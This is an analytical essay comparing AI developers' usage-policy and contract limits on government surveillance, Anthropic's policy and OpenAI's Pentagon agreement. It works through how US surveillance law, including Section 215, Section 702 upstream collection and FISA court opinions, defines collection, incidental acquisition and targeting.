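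Another clause forbids customers to unmask people who post anonymously or under a pseudonym, or to compile dossiers on individuals, but only if the purpose is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person. Cornelißen's summary mentions only harm, but "surveil" matters more for a government customer. An agency building a file on someone can hardly deny that it is watching that person, though it will rarely admit that it wants to harm them. A separate privacy clause forbids customers to build profiles from several sources for sale or disclosure without the subjects' agreement. It applies only when the profile serves some other prohibited use, so it does not exclude all data brokers.

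The policy also forbids customers to use Claude to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest, even if a person reviews the output. The 2025 clause covered only "determinations on criminal justice applications". In other sensitive areas, such as lending or asylum claims, a customer may rely on Claude's recommendation if a qualified person reviews it and the customer tells the person affected that AI was used.

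### What the carve-outs leave open

Anthropic exempts analysis or tracking that people have agreed to. It also exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research by courts and police.

The policy does not define consent. One of its examples is fraud screening on a financial account, which few account holders chose separately from the rest of the bank's terms. If accepting those terms counts as consent, an Anthropic customer could argue that people have also consented to whatever their weather app's terms allow, including the sale of their location. Anthropic very probably does not intend this, since it would defeat much of the ban, but the wording does not rule it out.

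The exemption for journalism is also narrower than it looks. Anthropic allows the exempted activities only if customers do not use them for the purposes the section prohibits, which include tracking someone's property without consent. A reporter who uses shipping records to follow a sanctioned businessman's yacht is doing exactly that. Read literally, the policy prohibits this work even though it is journalism. A sensible enforcement team would leave the reporter alone, but the policy does not clearly protect the reporter.

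Read literally, the current policy also prohibits searches for missing people, who cannot consent to them. The 2024 policy barred nearly all official law enforcement uses but made an exception for analysing data to locate missing persons. The current policy instead bars specific activities, plus any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs" people's liberties or human rights, and no longer lists that exception. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), that year's rewrite of the law enforcement rules did not change what was allowed, so Anthropic may still permit these searches, but a police force would have to ask to be sure.

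These are ordinary drafting problems that most customers will never encounter, but they show that a broad ban depends on the developer's discretion about when to enforce it. The Pentagon objected to this kind of discretion, which commercial customers can usually accept.

### The separate rules for governments

Government customers start with the same usage policy as everyone else. Anthropic's terms for those who buy through a reseller require them to comply with it. But the policy lets Anthropic sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. The 2024 policy contained the same sentence.

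The policy lists no prohibitions that a tailored contract must keep, and it does not require Anthropic to publish the terms it has agreed to. Someone who reads only the published policy therefore can't tell whether its surveillance section binds a particular agency.

In December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed carefully selected government bodies to use its models for "foreign intelligence analysis in accordance with applicable law", but kept the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic would consider factors including an agency's legal authorities and how much independent and democratic oversight it was under. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's potential for harm. The November 2026 policy does not name foreign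 intelligence or domestic surveillance, and it neither confirms nor withdraws the help page's terms, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

The help page also didn't fully reflect actual contracts. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work came to allow offensive cyber operations, which few readers of the page would have guessed, though Anthropic may distinguish "offensive" operations from the "malicious" ones on its list.

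### How Anthropic's public stand differed from its policy

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic defended a much narrower limit than the one in its public policy. It objected to "mass domestic surveillance", a phrase that does not appear in the usage policy. The nearest wording is in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which in April 2026 prohibited customers from using agents for "mass surveillance across multiple websites or platforms" in order to send messages or take "targeted actions". This rule seems aimed at people who scrape websites and then contact or harass the users. It does not define mass surveillance and would be a poor basis for deciding what an intelligence agency may do.

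The first difference is that the public policy applies even when one customer tracks one person, so a jealous husband who tracks his wife's phone violates it. A ban on "mass" surveillance would not cover him, and it would probably not cover an agency that followed one American with a warrant.

The limit also depends on who or where the person is. The public policy protects people everywhere, whereas Anthropic told the Pentagon that it supported foreign intelligence work. "Domestic" surveillance most naturally means surveillance inside the United States, but Judge Lin described the restriction as one on surveillance of Americans. These readings differ for a German student in Ohio and an American living in Berlin, so a contract would have to specify which of them it protects.

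Anthropic could not have offered the Pentagon its public wording on surveillance, because that wording depends on consent. Foreign spies and arms dealers do not consent to being watched, so a consent rule would prohibit nearly all intelligence work. Having decided to support such work, Anthropic needed another way to separate acceptable from unacceptable surveillance, and it relied on the terms "mass" and "domestic". It has not published a definition of either.

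The difference also helps explain why officials complained about Anthropic well before the Pentagon dispute. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's public policy had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It is a serious obstacle for such agencies, whose daily work includes following people without their consent. Their complaint is stronger than the Pentagon's later one, which concerned two exceptions to an otherwise permissive contract.

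### OpenAI's original clause

OpenAI's restrictions have tended to follow the law more closely. Its public policy in September 2025 restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Gizmodo pointed out that this wording may allow customers to do monitoring that the law authorises. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, agreed on 27 February 2026, took a similar approach.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces several paragraphs of the contract, which allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". In intelligence activities, any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these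 authorities". It also forbids use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it.

The ban on unconstrained monitoring prohibited very little, because every official surveillance programme has some constraints. Section 702 has three sets of court-approved procedures, and the FISA court had approved even the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that Snowden revealed. A government lawyer could have described both as constrained. The phrase "private information" left another gap. Axios' *Scoop* noted that it would have let the Pentagon use location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers, which is close to the use that Anthropic had refused. The closing words, "as consistent with these authorities", are not quite grammatical, but they most likely mean that the Pentagon may do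 any monitoring that the listed laws allow.

OpenAI described the clause as much stronger than the published paragraphs, which do not mention mass surveillance. It said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract "made explicit" that lawful use did not include it.

OpenAI also claimed that the contract refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today", so that the present standards would still apply if Congress or the Pentagon loosened the rules. This would be valuable while the future of Section 702 is undecided. However, the published paragraphs specify a particular version of only one document, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons dated 25 January 2023. They cite the surveillance statutes by their ordinary names and the years Congress first passed them. Nobody can sensibly read "1978" as freezing FISA in its original form, since that would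 exclude Section 702. If the contract does freeze surveillance law as it stood in February 2026, the wording that does so is outside the published paragraphs.

### The March amendment

After heavy criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. OpenAI published two additional sentences on 2 March. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not signed it. Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal.

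The first added sentence provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. The second sentence explains the first and opens with the phrase "For the avoidance of doubt". It records that the Department "understands this limitation to prohibit" three things when they are "deliberate": tracking these people, monitoring them and putting them under surveillance, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

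The new ban is a real improvement because it does not depend on the word "unconstrained" and expressly covers purchased data. It also omits the word "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American. Adding "nationals" makes little difference because nearly all US nationals are citizens. Many visa holders and undocumented residents remain outside the ban. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, thought the language was significantly better than the original. Other lawyers agreed that it was better but doubted that it would work, partly because "intentionally" and "deliberate" may exclude data about Americans that an agency obtains while targeting someone else.

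The amendment adds to the original contract, so the permission for "all lawful purposes" and the old clause on unconstrained monitoring both remain. Courts usually let a specific term prevail over a general one, which favours the new ban, but a contract can set its own order of priority.

The contract's ban opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws," which can be read in two ways. Suppose a Pentagon office wants the model to search location records it has lawfully bought, to see where certain Americans have been. If the opening words limit the ban's scope, a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and FISA also complies with the contract, and the office may go ahead. If they only record the parties' view that the ban is consistent with those laws, the ban covers even lawful searches, and the office may not run this one.

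The text supports the stricter reading. The contract already confined the Pentagon to lawful purposes, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would add nothing, and courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a term with no effect. The clause also expressly mentions purchased data, which would be odd if it allowed every lawful use of that data. But the Pentagon's behaviour supports the looser reading. It had just broken with Anthropic over limits stricter than the law, and one of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the matter "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." An official who believed that existing law already prohibited such surveillance could have accepted the amendment without seeing it as a concession.

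Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how a hostile government lawyer might use the phrase "the Department understands". The lawyer would argue that the drafters could have written "this limitation prohibits" and must have had a reason for choosing something weaker. On that argument, the sentence containing the phrase only describes what one party thought and does not prohibit anything.

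This criticism seems weaker than the one about applicable laws. Phrases like "for the avoidance of doubt" ordinarily introduce an explanation of what a term means, and a party that has put its understanding in writing will have trouble persuading a judge that it meant something else. A later defence secretary could announce a new interpretation, but a court would normally ask what the parties meant when they made the agreement. Still, if both sides meant the same thing, neither would have lost anything by using the plainer wording. If the Pentagon resisted it, that was probably because an outright prohibition would look like a concession to a supplier.

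Carson also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" may imply observation that continues over time. An analyst who checks a woman's location every morning is tracking her, but it is less clear that the word covers a single search for people who visited a particular mosque and later booked a flight to New York. That search could reveal the religion and travel plans of hundreds of people, and the analyst could run a different one the next day.

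"Surveillance", the third word in the list, does not clearly cover what the other two leave out. Carson pointed out that a government lawyer might give it the meaning it has in FISA, which does not include the analysis of commercial data. That reading is hard to reconcile with a sentence that expressly refers to commercial data. But the reference does not settle how long someone must be watched before it counts as surveillance, so the objection about persistence still stands. It is the most serious of the three objections, because language models make it easy to run single searches across large databases.

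Anthropic's November policy deals with this point better. It also uses the words "track" and "monitoring", but it distinguishes tracking "on an ongoing basis" from tracking by analysing stored data, which implies that the second kind need not be continuous. A similar phrase would have improved OpenAI's amendment, as would a sentence stating that a single query can count as monitoring.

### The promise about intelligence agencies

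OpenAI also reported an assurance that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use its services. This could matter more in practice than the two added sentences, because excluding the NSA avoids many arguments about how its analysts would use the model.

The assurance does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI published, though, and the company has described it in different ways. Its web page says serving these agencies would require "a new agreement". Axios quoted Altman referring to "a follow-on modification" of the existing contract, which sounds like a smaller step. It is also unclear whether the assurance covers intelligence staff who work elsewhere in the Pentagon, such as at a military command.

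### Comparing the restrictions

The table compares the restrictions. The row for Anthropic's position in the Pentagon dispute is based on the company's public statements because the draft clauses remain unpublished.

| Restriction | Who is protected | What it forbids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public policy, November 2026 | Anyone | Tracking without consent, live or from stored data, and building tools for it | Anthropic can agree to different terms with a government |
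| Anthropic's exceptions page, December 2025 | Presumably people in the United States | "Domestic surveillance" | No definition, and possibly out of date |
| Anthropic's position in the Pentagon dispute | Americans | Mass surveillance | No published definition |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February 2026 | U.S. persons | "Unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Probably allows whatever the listed laws allow |
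| OpenAI's amendment, March 2026 | U.S. persons and nationals | Intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | May depend on existing law, and may not cover single searches |

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but that request doesn't show what Google, Microsoft, xAI or Meta have accepted. Their policies and contracts need to be read separately.

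OpenAI claimed in February that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check this because neither company has published its full contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, warned that a contract can be understood only as a whole, because later clauses on definitions or remedies often weaken earlier ones.

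Part of OpenAI's claim rests on terms outside the surveillance clauses. The company said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances in the work. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, asked what would happen if those safety systems blocked a lawful use. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safeguards. The published paragraphs do not establish which would prevail.

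## When does the government "collect" information?

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's contract defines surveillance, so a government lawyer applying them would probably use agencies' existing definitions. Those definitions differ even on what counts as collecting data, the first stage of surveillance. Under one of them, an agency could hold an email for months without having "collected" it.

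### The official definitions

*DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), a regulation for the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, counted information as "collected" only when an employee received it for use in official duties. Data obtained electronically counted "only when it has been processed into intelligible form." This definition of collection makes sense for tips. If a stranger sends an Army intelligence office a letter about a neighbour, the office has done nothing to the neighbour until someone there accepts the letter. The definition makes less sense for interception, because an agency that taps a cable has acted before it processes any of the data. The timing mattered because the regulation's limits on collecting information about Americans applied only once the information counted as collected.

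An internal intelligence document published by The Intercept (2014) went further and explained collection as gathering "plus" an affirmative act by an employee that shows intent to use or keep the information.

The 1982 regulation also defined "electronic surveillance" as acquiring a nonpublic communication by electronic means without a party's consent. That definition did not require anyone to process or use the communication, so an agency could conduct electronic surveillance of a person before it had "collected" anything about them.

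In August 2016 the Pentagon replaced these rules with Manual 5240.01, which defines information as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. This is close to what most people mean by "collect". But the manual excludes reports that another intelligence agency has circulated and information that only passes momentarily through an agency's computers.

FISA regulates "electronic surveillance" and defines it in several ways. One definition in *Public Law 95-511* (1978), the original Act, applies only when the government intentionally targets a particular, known U.S. person in the United States. *Electronic Surveillance*, an archived Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, describes another definition without this requirement. That definition covers acquiring the contents of calls or messages carried by wire when at least one party is in the United States, the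 acquisition happens there, and no party consents. Neither definition depends on whether a person reads the message, but FISA does not define "acquisition".

To see the difference, suppose the cousin in Ohio emails the overseas chemicals broker. NSA equipment copies the email from a cable in New Jersey on 1 March, software turns the data into readable text on 3 March, and an analyst opens and saves it on 10 June.

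| Definition | When the email counts |
|---|---|
| 1982 regulation | 3 March at the earliest, when the text becomes readable |
| 1982 regulation, as the internal document explained it | 10 June, when the analyst saves it |
| 2016 manual | 1 March, when the NSA receives it |
| FISA, wire communications | 1 March, when the equipment acquires it in the United States |
| FISA, targeted U.S. persons | Never, because the cousin is not the target |

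If the NSA had copied the email from a cable in France, FISA's wire definition would not have applied either, and the interception would have fallen under Executive Order 12333.

### How "relevant" came to cover nearly all phone records

The Pentagon published its narrow definition in a regulation, but the government kept its interpretation of Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act secret for seven years. The section allowed the FBI to obtain court orders for business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. From 2006, according to PCLOB, the FISA court accepted the government's argument that the section permitted bulk collection of call records. Phone companies then gave the NSA records of nearly all calls in the United States. The records contained the numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not the conversation.

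In *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013), published after the Snowden leaks, the U.S. government argued that the database was relevant as a whole, without claiming that every call had something to do with terrorism. It said analysts needed the irrelevant records too, because they could trace a suspect's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, only if the records were already in one place, and nobody could know in advance which records they would need.

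The government also promised that analysts would search the database only for numbers they had specific grounds to suspect. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011, which mainly concerns Section 702, the court found in 2009 that this rule had been "so frequently and systemically violated" that it had never worked properly. The court had relied on this safeguard in approving the bulk acquisition.

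In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA's programme. It also found that the programme conflicted with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits what phone companies may disclose. Section 215 let the FBI obtain a business's existing records for a particular investigation, but the NSA's programme bore "almost no resemblance to that description" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA received them. The majority also objected that the government's reading had no natural limit, because almost any large set of records becomes "relevant" if it is enough that a computer might find something useful in it.

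According to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, the board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of a counterterrorism investigation. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, considered the government's legal reading reasonable. Officials also valued the programme for ruling out connections, such as by quickly establishing that a plotter abroad had no contacts in the United States. This was useful, but investigators could have learned much of it by asking phone companies about particular numbers.

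A year after the board recommended ending the programme, EFF noted that the government had still not done so. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. Congress banned the practice the following month in the USA Freedom Act, and the programme ended that November. The NSA could still request records connected to a specific search term, but the phone companies kept the rest. The NSA gave up this narrower programme in 2019.

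A usage policy could fail in the same way. If a contract let an agency analyse Americans' data when it was "relevant to a foreign intelligence purpose", the agency could argue that a model needs the whole database to find the relevant part. Requiring the agency to name a person, account or number for each search would block that argument.

### "Not wittingly"

In March 2013, three months before the leaks, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". The NSA was receiving nearly all US call records at the time.

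Clapper later told NBC that to him, collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and opening it. In that sense the NSA had collected little, because analysts never looked at most of the records. Even the 1982 regulation hardly supports this defence, because the phone records arrived in readable form and the NSA received them to use them. Clapper also gave the Senate a different explanation, that he had not been thinking of the phone records programme. If so, the definition had nothing to do with his answer. The ambiguity still gave him a defence he would not have had if Wyden had asked whether the NSA "obtained" the records.

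Wyden had reason to press the point. The timeline in *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017), from the national security blog emptywheel, shows that in July 2011 he and Senator Mark Udall asked Clapper whether anyone could estimate how many people in the United States had their communications reviewed under Section 702. Within two weeks, Clapper refused to give numbers. Three weeks later, the government gave the FISA court the results of a manual count of sampled messages, and in September NSA analysts completed a further check in 48 hours.

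This only partly supports the blog's conclusion that the agencies could have answered the senators. The NSA was counting messages sent entirely within the United States, which is easier than identifying every American in a database, and the court complained that the count left the number of U.S. persons unclear. Still, the NSA could evidently have roughly estimated something close to what the senators wanted.

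### Traffic that is scanned and discarded

The sampled messages came from "upstream" collection, one of two ways the NSA obtains internet communications under Section 702. The other, Prism, takes a target's messages from providers such as Google. Upstream takes messages in transit from the companies that run the internet's main cables, such as AT&T. Filters try to exclude traffic that begins and ends in the United States. Equipment then searches the remaining traffic for selectors, such as the broker's email address, keeps whatever contains one, and discards the rest. New America's *OTI Applauds End to NSA "About Collection"* (2017) describes this search as scanning the contents of all the communications on the cable.

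The government says it acquires only the communications it keeps, while critics say that scanning communications also counts as acquiring them. Common Dreams' *Flawed Oversight Board Report Endorses NSA's General Warrants* (2014) accused the oversight board of skipping "the essential privacy problem", which it identified as the government's access to nearly all internet traffic, including what it later discards. FISA does not define "acquisition", which leaves room for both views, and a contract that used the word without defining it would have the same ambiguity.

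Upstream also brought in messages that no target had sent or received. Until 2017 the NSA kept what it called "about" communications, messages that only mentioned a selector. If two strangers discussed the broker by email and one typed the broker's address, the equipment could keep that email. The equipment also copied whole "transactions", the units in which data crosses the network, which can each bundle many messages. Techdirt's *Privacy And Civil Liberties Board Mostly Unconcerned About PRISM Or Backbone Tapping* (2014) quotes the oversight board's explanation that one matching message was enough for the NSA to acquire the entire bundle, if one end of the transaction was foreign.

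### The FISA court's 2011 opinion

The government first told the FISA court about the bundles in May 2011, although the NSA had been acquiring them since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008. Judge John Bates wrote that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme.

Bates's opinion contains the most detailed public figures on upstream. The NSA acquired about 13.25 million upstream transactions in the first half of 2011. Its analysts examined a random sample of 50,440 and found that 5,081 were bundles, ten of which contained at least one message sent entirely within the United States. Scaled up, the sample implied between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. Bates then applied the rate of ten in 5,081 to the transactions that held only one message, and concluded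 that the NSA might be acquiring up to 46,000 more domestic messages a year.

The figure of 46,000 is an upper limit and probably far too high. According to the U.S. government's *Govt Letter to FISC with Additional Information re 702* (2011), analysts checked the 45,359 single messages in the sample and found none that was wholly domestic. By the usual statistical rule for a sample with no positive cases, this suggests fewer than about 1,600 such messages a year. Bates had stronger evidence for his separate concern that the bundles also brought in tens of thousands of messages a year from people in the United States, or Americans elsewhere, who had little or no connection to the target.

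The opinion's most quoted statistic is even less reliable. Bates put total Section 702 collection at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about 9 per cent of them from upstream. Savage (2016), in *Do the upstream v. Prism collection numbers from Judge Bates' 2011 opinion*, suspected that this total counted each bundle as one communication. The government's letter supports his suspicion, since its upstream total of 13,256,067 "communications" matches the number of transactions. An official had given reporters an example of a bundle with 15 emails. If that were the average, upstream would have supplied 63.6 million messages a year instead of 26.5 million. Schneier (2017), in *What the NSA Collects via 702*, reported that Savage later obtained more documents and concluded that the widely cited numbers "are wrong". A contract that defined "mass" surveillance by a number of records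 would likewise have to specify what counts as one record.

The domestic messages were a minuscule share of everything the NSA acquired, but Wittes and Bateman pointed out on Lawfare, a national security law site, that there were considerably more of them than one would guess from the percentage.

The legal question was whether the NSA had acquired these messages intentionally. Section 702 required procedures designed to prevent the intentional acquisition of any communication whose sender and recipients were all known, at the time of acquisition, to be in the United States. The government argued that it had acquired the domestic messages by accident, since it had filters meant to exclude them. Bates disagreed, reasoning that the equipment was working as designed and that people ordinarily intend a result they know is substantially certain to follow from their actions.

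But Bates still approved the targeting procedures. The equipment could not tell whether any particular message was domestic, so the NSA did not "know" that when it acquired the message, even though it knew it was acquiring thousands of domestic messages. Bates conceded that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law. He rejected the minimization procedures because they let the NSA keep too much unrelated material about Americans, and he found that the proposed collection violated the Fourth Amendment. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved corrected procedures later that year.

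Under Bates's reasoning, a side effect is intentional if the agency knows it is certain to happen. This matters for OpenAI's amendment, because critics fear that the word "intentionally" excuses side effects. A court reading a contract would not have to follow Bates, but his opinion gives OpenAI a respectable argument that the amendment covers side effects the agency knows are certain. The argument would be much weaker if the clause protected only people "known at the time" to be Americans, because people's nationality will seldom be known when a model sorts millions of records.

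### The end of "about" collection

The corrected procedures restricted access to the riskiest upstream data, but analysts did not always obey them. On 28 April 2017, after a review, the NSA (2017) announced that it would stop upstream collection of messages that only mentioned a target. Nextgov's *NSA halts Section 702 'upstream' collection* (2017) traced the decision to "inadvertent compliance incidents" involving information about U.S. persons. According to Wired, the NSA also promised to delete most of the upstream internet data it already held.

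The Intercept's *NSA Backs Down on Major Surveillance Program That Captured Americans' Communications* (2017) reported that the change was voluntary and did not affect Prism. In 2024, Congress barred the NSA from restarting "about" collection. The NSA still scans traffic for messages to and from its targets, because it cannot find them on a cable without examining the traffic that passes through it.

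The phone records programme and upstream both relied on rules about what analysts could do with data the NSA already had, and analysts broke those rules for years. This is a good argument for controlling acquisition, since nobody can misuse data that the agency never obtained. Benjamin Wittes has proposed a definition of mass surveillance that depends on acquisition alone. A rule about acquisition is less useful to an AI developer, because the government has usually obtained the data before it uses the developer's model.

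### When a model reads the data

Unlike an upstream filter, which checks whether a message contains a certain string of characters, a language model can check whether the writer sounds frightened, is short of money or has lost faith in the government. The official definitions were not written with such software in mind. The 1982 regulation tied collection to receipt by an "employee", defined as a person, including a contractor. If an employee must also show an intent to use the information before it counts as collected, an agency could have a model analyze a billion messages without "collecting" any of them.

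The 2016 manual avoids most of this problem by counting receipt as collection, but its exception for data that passes momentarily through a computer creates another. Suppose a model reads messages as they cross an agency's system, keeps none of them, and records only that a certain woman is probably pregnant. The better reading is that the agency has collected that information, which is the most sensitive thing in the messages, though the exception was probably meant for ordinary network traffic.

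Some people think machine reading is harmless until a person sees the result. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the Washington Post in 2005 that computers do not invade privacy by sifting data, because they are not sentient, and that sifting keeps people from reading most private messages. The argument has considerable merit. Spam filters examine nearly everyone's email, and few people feel watched. If an analyst has 10,000 messages and a model picks out the 20 that concern a weapons shipment, nobody has to read the other 9,980. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it held that a drug-sniffing dog's sniff of luggage in a public place is not a search, largely because it reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs.

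But the comparison depends on how little the dog reveals. A model asked to find Americans who might sympathise with a foreign government has to assess everyone whose messages it reads, including those it clears. Its output is new information about them, which may not appear in any single message. That information can affect someone before any official reads it, for instance if software uses a risk score to select travellers for questioning. People who know that a machine is assessing their messages may write less freely, even if no human follows up. Automated reading, even when it works perfectly, also removes the practical protection that Amodei described.

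Posner's argument therefore works for a filter that reports only a match and keeps nothing about anyone else, but not for a model that leaves behind a summary, score or label about a person. This suggests that a usage policy could test whether the agency has new information about someone after the model runs, without settling whether software can "read" in the human sense.

### What a ban on "collection" would miss

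A policy that banned only collection would allow a model to analyze data the government already has. The NSA had already collected the phone records by any ordinary definition, so a model that used them to map the friendships of everyone in Ohio would have collected nothing. An agency using the 1982 definition could also have argued that it had not yet collected the unprocessed messages in its databases. That definition no longer applies, but its history is a reason not to let the customer decide what "collected" means. Anthropic's ban on tracking through "previously collected data" is otherwise strong, but it would be safer if it referred to data the customer holds.

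Naming acquisition, storage and analysis separately in a policy fixes specific problems. "Acquire" covers messages that nobody has read, and it would also apply to an AI agent that gathers data itself, provided the policy states whether traffic that is scanned and then discarded counts as acquired. A rule on storage can cover a model's summaries and scores as well as the original messages. A rule on analysis covers data that the agency lawfully obtained years earlier, and it should expressly include automated analysis whose results no person has seen.

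Separate rules can also differ in strictness, which is useful because a complete ban on analysing Americans' messages would sometimes harm the people it was meant to protect. The NSA found the domestic messages in its upstream data only because analysts examined a sample, and it had to recognise such messages before it could delete them. A model could do this work faster and without a person reading the messages. A developer that forbids bulk analysis should therefore allow it for finding data the agency must delete, and require the agency to delete the model's notes too.

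## Does it count if the target is a foreigner abroad?

Agencies acquire many Americans' messages without targeting an American. For example, an agency that targets a chemicals broker overseas may also collect messages from the broker's cousin in Ohio. A developer that bans surveillance of Americans has to decide whether the ban covers the cousin. US surveillance law treats this mostly as a question of what the agency intended, as does OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

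### Incidental, inadvertent and reverse-targeted collection

The government obtained the cousin's messages through incidental collection, as a side effect of targeting the broker. Inadvertent collection happens by mistake, such as when an analyst mistypes the broker's address and receives the email of a dentist in Denver. In reverse targeting, the analyst targets the broker in order to get the cousin's messages. Reverse targeting and incidental collection can produce the same emails, but reverse targeting is illegal because of the analyst's reason for choosing the broker.

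According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), agencies may keep and use incidentally collected messages under their minimization procedures, but must generally destroy what they acquire by mistake. Congress expected incidental collection when it passed Section 702. The report quotes the Senate intelligence committee as writing that it is "simply not possible" to monitor someone without also collecting information about the people they talk to.

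Police wiretaps also pick up people who happen to call a suspect, but the target must be a suspected criminal or foreign agent, and a judge must first find probable cause. Under Section 702, PCLOB notes, the target may be a blameless person who knows something useful, and no judge reviews the choice. An American can mostly avoid wiretaps by avoiding criminals, but cannot tell which foreign relative or business contact the NSA thinks has useful information.

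Reverse targeting is illegal because it would let agencies avoid the individual court order that FISA normally requires for surveillance of someone in the United States. The ban applies only when the purpose of targeting a foreigner is to target "a particular, known person" believed to be in the country. An analyst does not break the ban by targeting the broker in the hope of discovering unidentified American buyers. PCLOB describes discovering contacts between targets and people in the United States as one of the programme's purposes. It is also unclear from the statute how the ban applies when an analyst is interested in both the broker and the cousin.

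By 2014 the government had found only two cases of reverse targeting, and in both the analysts had badly misunderstood the rule. The practice may well be rare, since Justice Department staff review every targeting decision. But the two cases are better evidence that reviewers catch honest mistakes than that nobody evades the rule. An analyst who understands the rule, unlike one who misunderstands it, has a reason to hide the motive and can do so by writing down a plausible interest in the broker.

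Mistakes about a target's nationality or location also seem uncommon. In 2013 the Justice Department reviewed a year of data and found that 0.4 per cent of the NSA's targeting decisions had selected an American or someone in the United States. At that rate, the 349,823 targets of 2025 would include roughly 1,400 errors. But the rate covers only errors that someone noticed. PCLOB reported that the NSA's checks for targets who had entered the United States were incomplete for more than a year, and missing for some selectors.

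### How many Americans are affected

The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it acquires under Section 702. It does publish the number of targets, which has nearly quadrupled since 2013, when it was 89,138. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives 129,080 for 2017, and ODNI gives 268,590 for 2023. The number has risen every year except 2020, when the pandemic probably reduced it. ODNI counts each email address or phone number as a separate target until it learns that several belong to the same target, so the totals may be too high.

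In 2014 PCLOB wrote that lawmakers and the public did not have "even a rough estimate" of how many Americans' communications the programme acquired. The executive branch had explained that the agencies often could not tell an author's nationality from a message, and acquired far too many messages to check each one. It added that checking would invade privacy, because staff would have to read messages they might otherwise never open.

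The board proposed partial counts instead, such as the number of phone calls with one end in the United States and the number of messages that analysts recognise as American in their ordinary work. These would have left out most messages from Prism, the larger of the two collection methods. ODNI now publishes how often agencies search for Americans and how many of their identities the NSA reveals, but it publishes no estimate of how many communications of Americans the agencies hold. In June 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that a meaningful estimate was still not feasible.

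The privacy objection to counting Americans' messages is weaker now that a language model could process a random sample, estimate which writers were American and report only the total. Staff would still have to check some of the estimates to measure the error rate, but they would read far fewer messages than if they did the count themselves. A developer's ban on analysing Americans' messages should allow this kind of count.

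The most detailed public evidence comes from messages that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA. Gellman, Tate and Soltani (2014) spent four months investigating them for the Washington Post article *NSA-Intercepted Data of Innocent Bystanders Far Outnumber Targeted Names*. The sample contained about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations and 7,900 documents, from more than 11,000 online accounts. The NSA had collected them through its Prism and Upstream programs between 2009 and 2012.

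About nine in ten account holders were not targets. Nearly half of the files contained a name, email address or other detail that the NSA had marked as belonging to a US citizen or resident. Analysts had masked more than 65,000 such references, but the reporters found nearly 900 other email addresses that were strongly linked to Americans and had not been masked.

The nine in ten include foreigners, and a file could contain a masked reference without involving any American, so these figures do not mean that most of the people were American. The masked terms included US universities and fast-food chains, and references to the "minimized U.S. president" appeared 1,227 times. The files were the ones Snowden took, and they may not be typical. The reporters calculated that if they were, the 89,138 targets of 2013 would correspond to nearly 900,000 accounts under surveillance. The same ratio would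 give about 3.5 million accounts for 2025, but that number is only an illustration because the NSA has changed its methods since 2013.

The files are more useful for showing how much the term "incidental" can cover. When a target entered a chat room, the NSA collected the words and identities of everyone who posted there, and also recorded people who only read. One analyst noted "1 target, 38 others on there". Sometimes the NSA targeted the internet address of a server that hundreds of people used.

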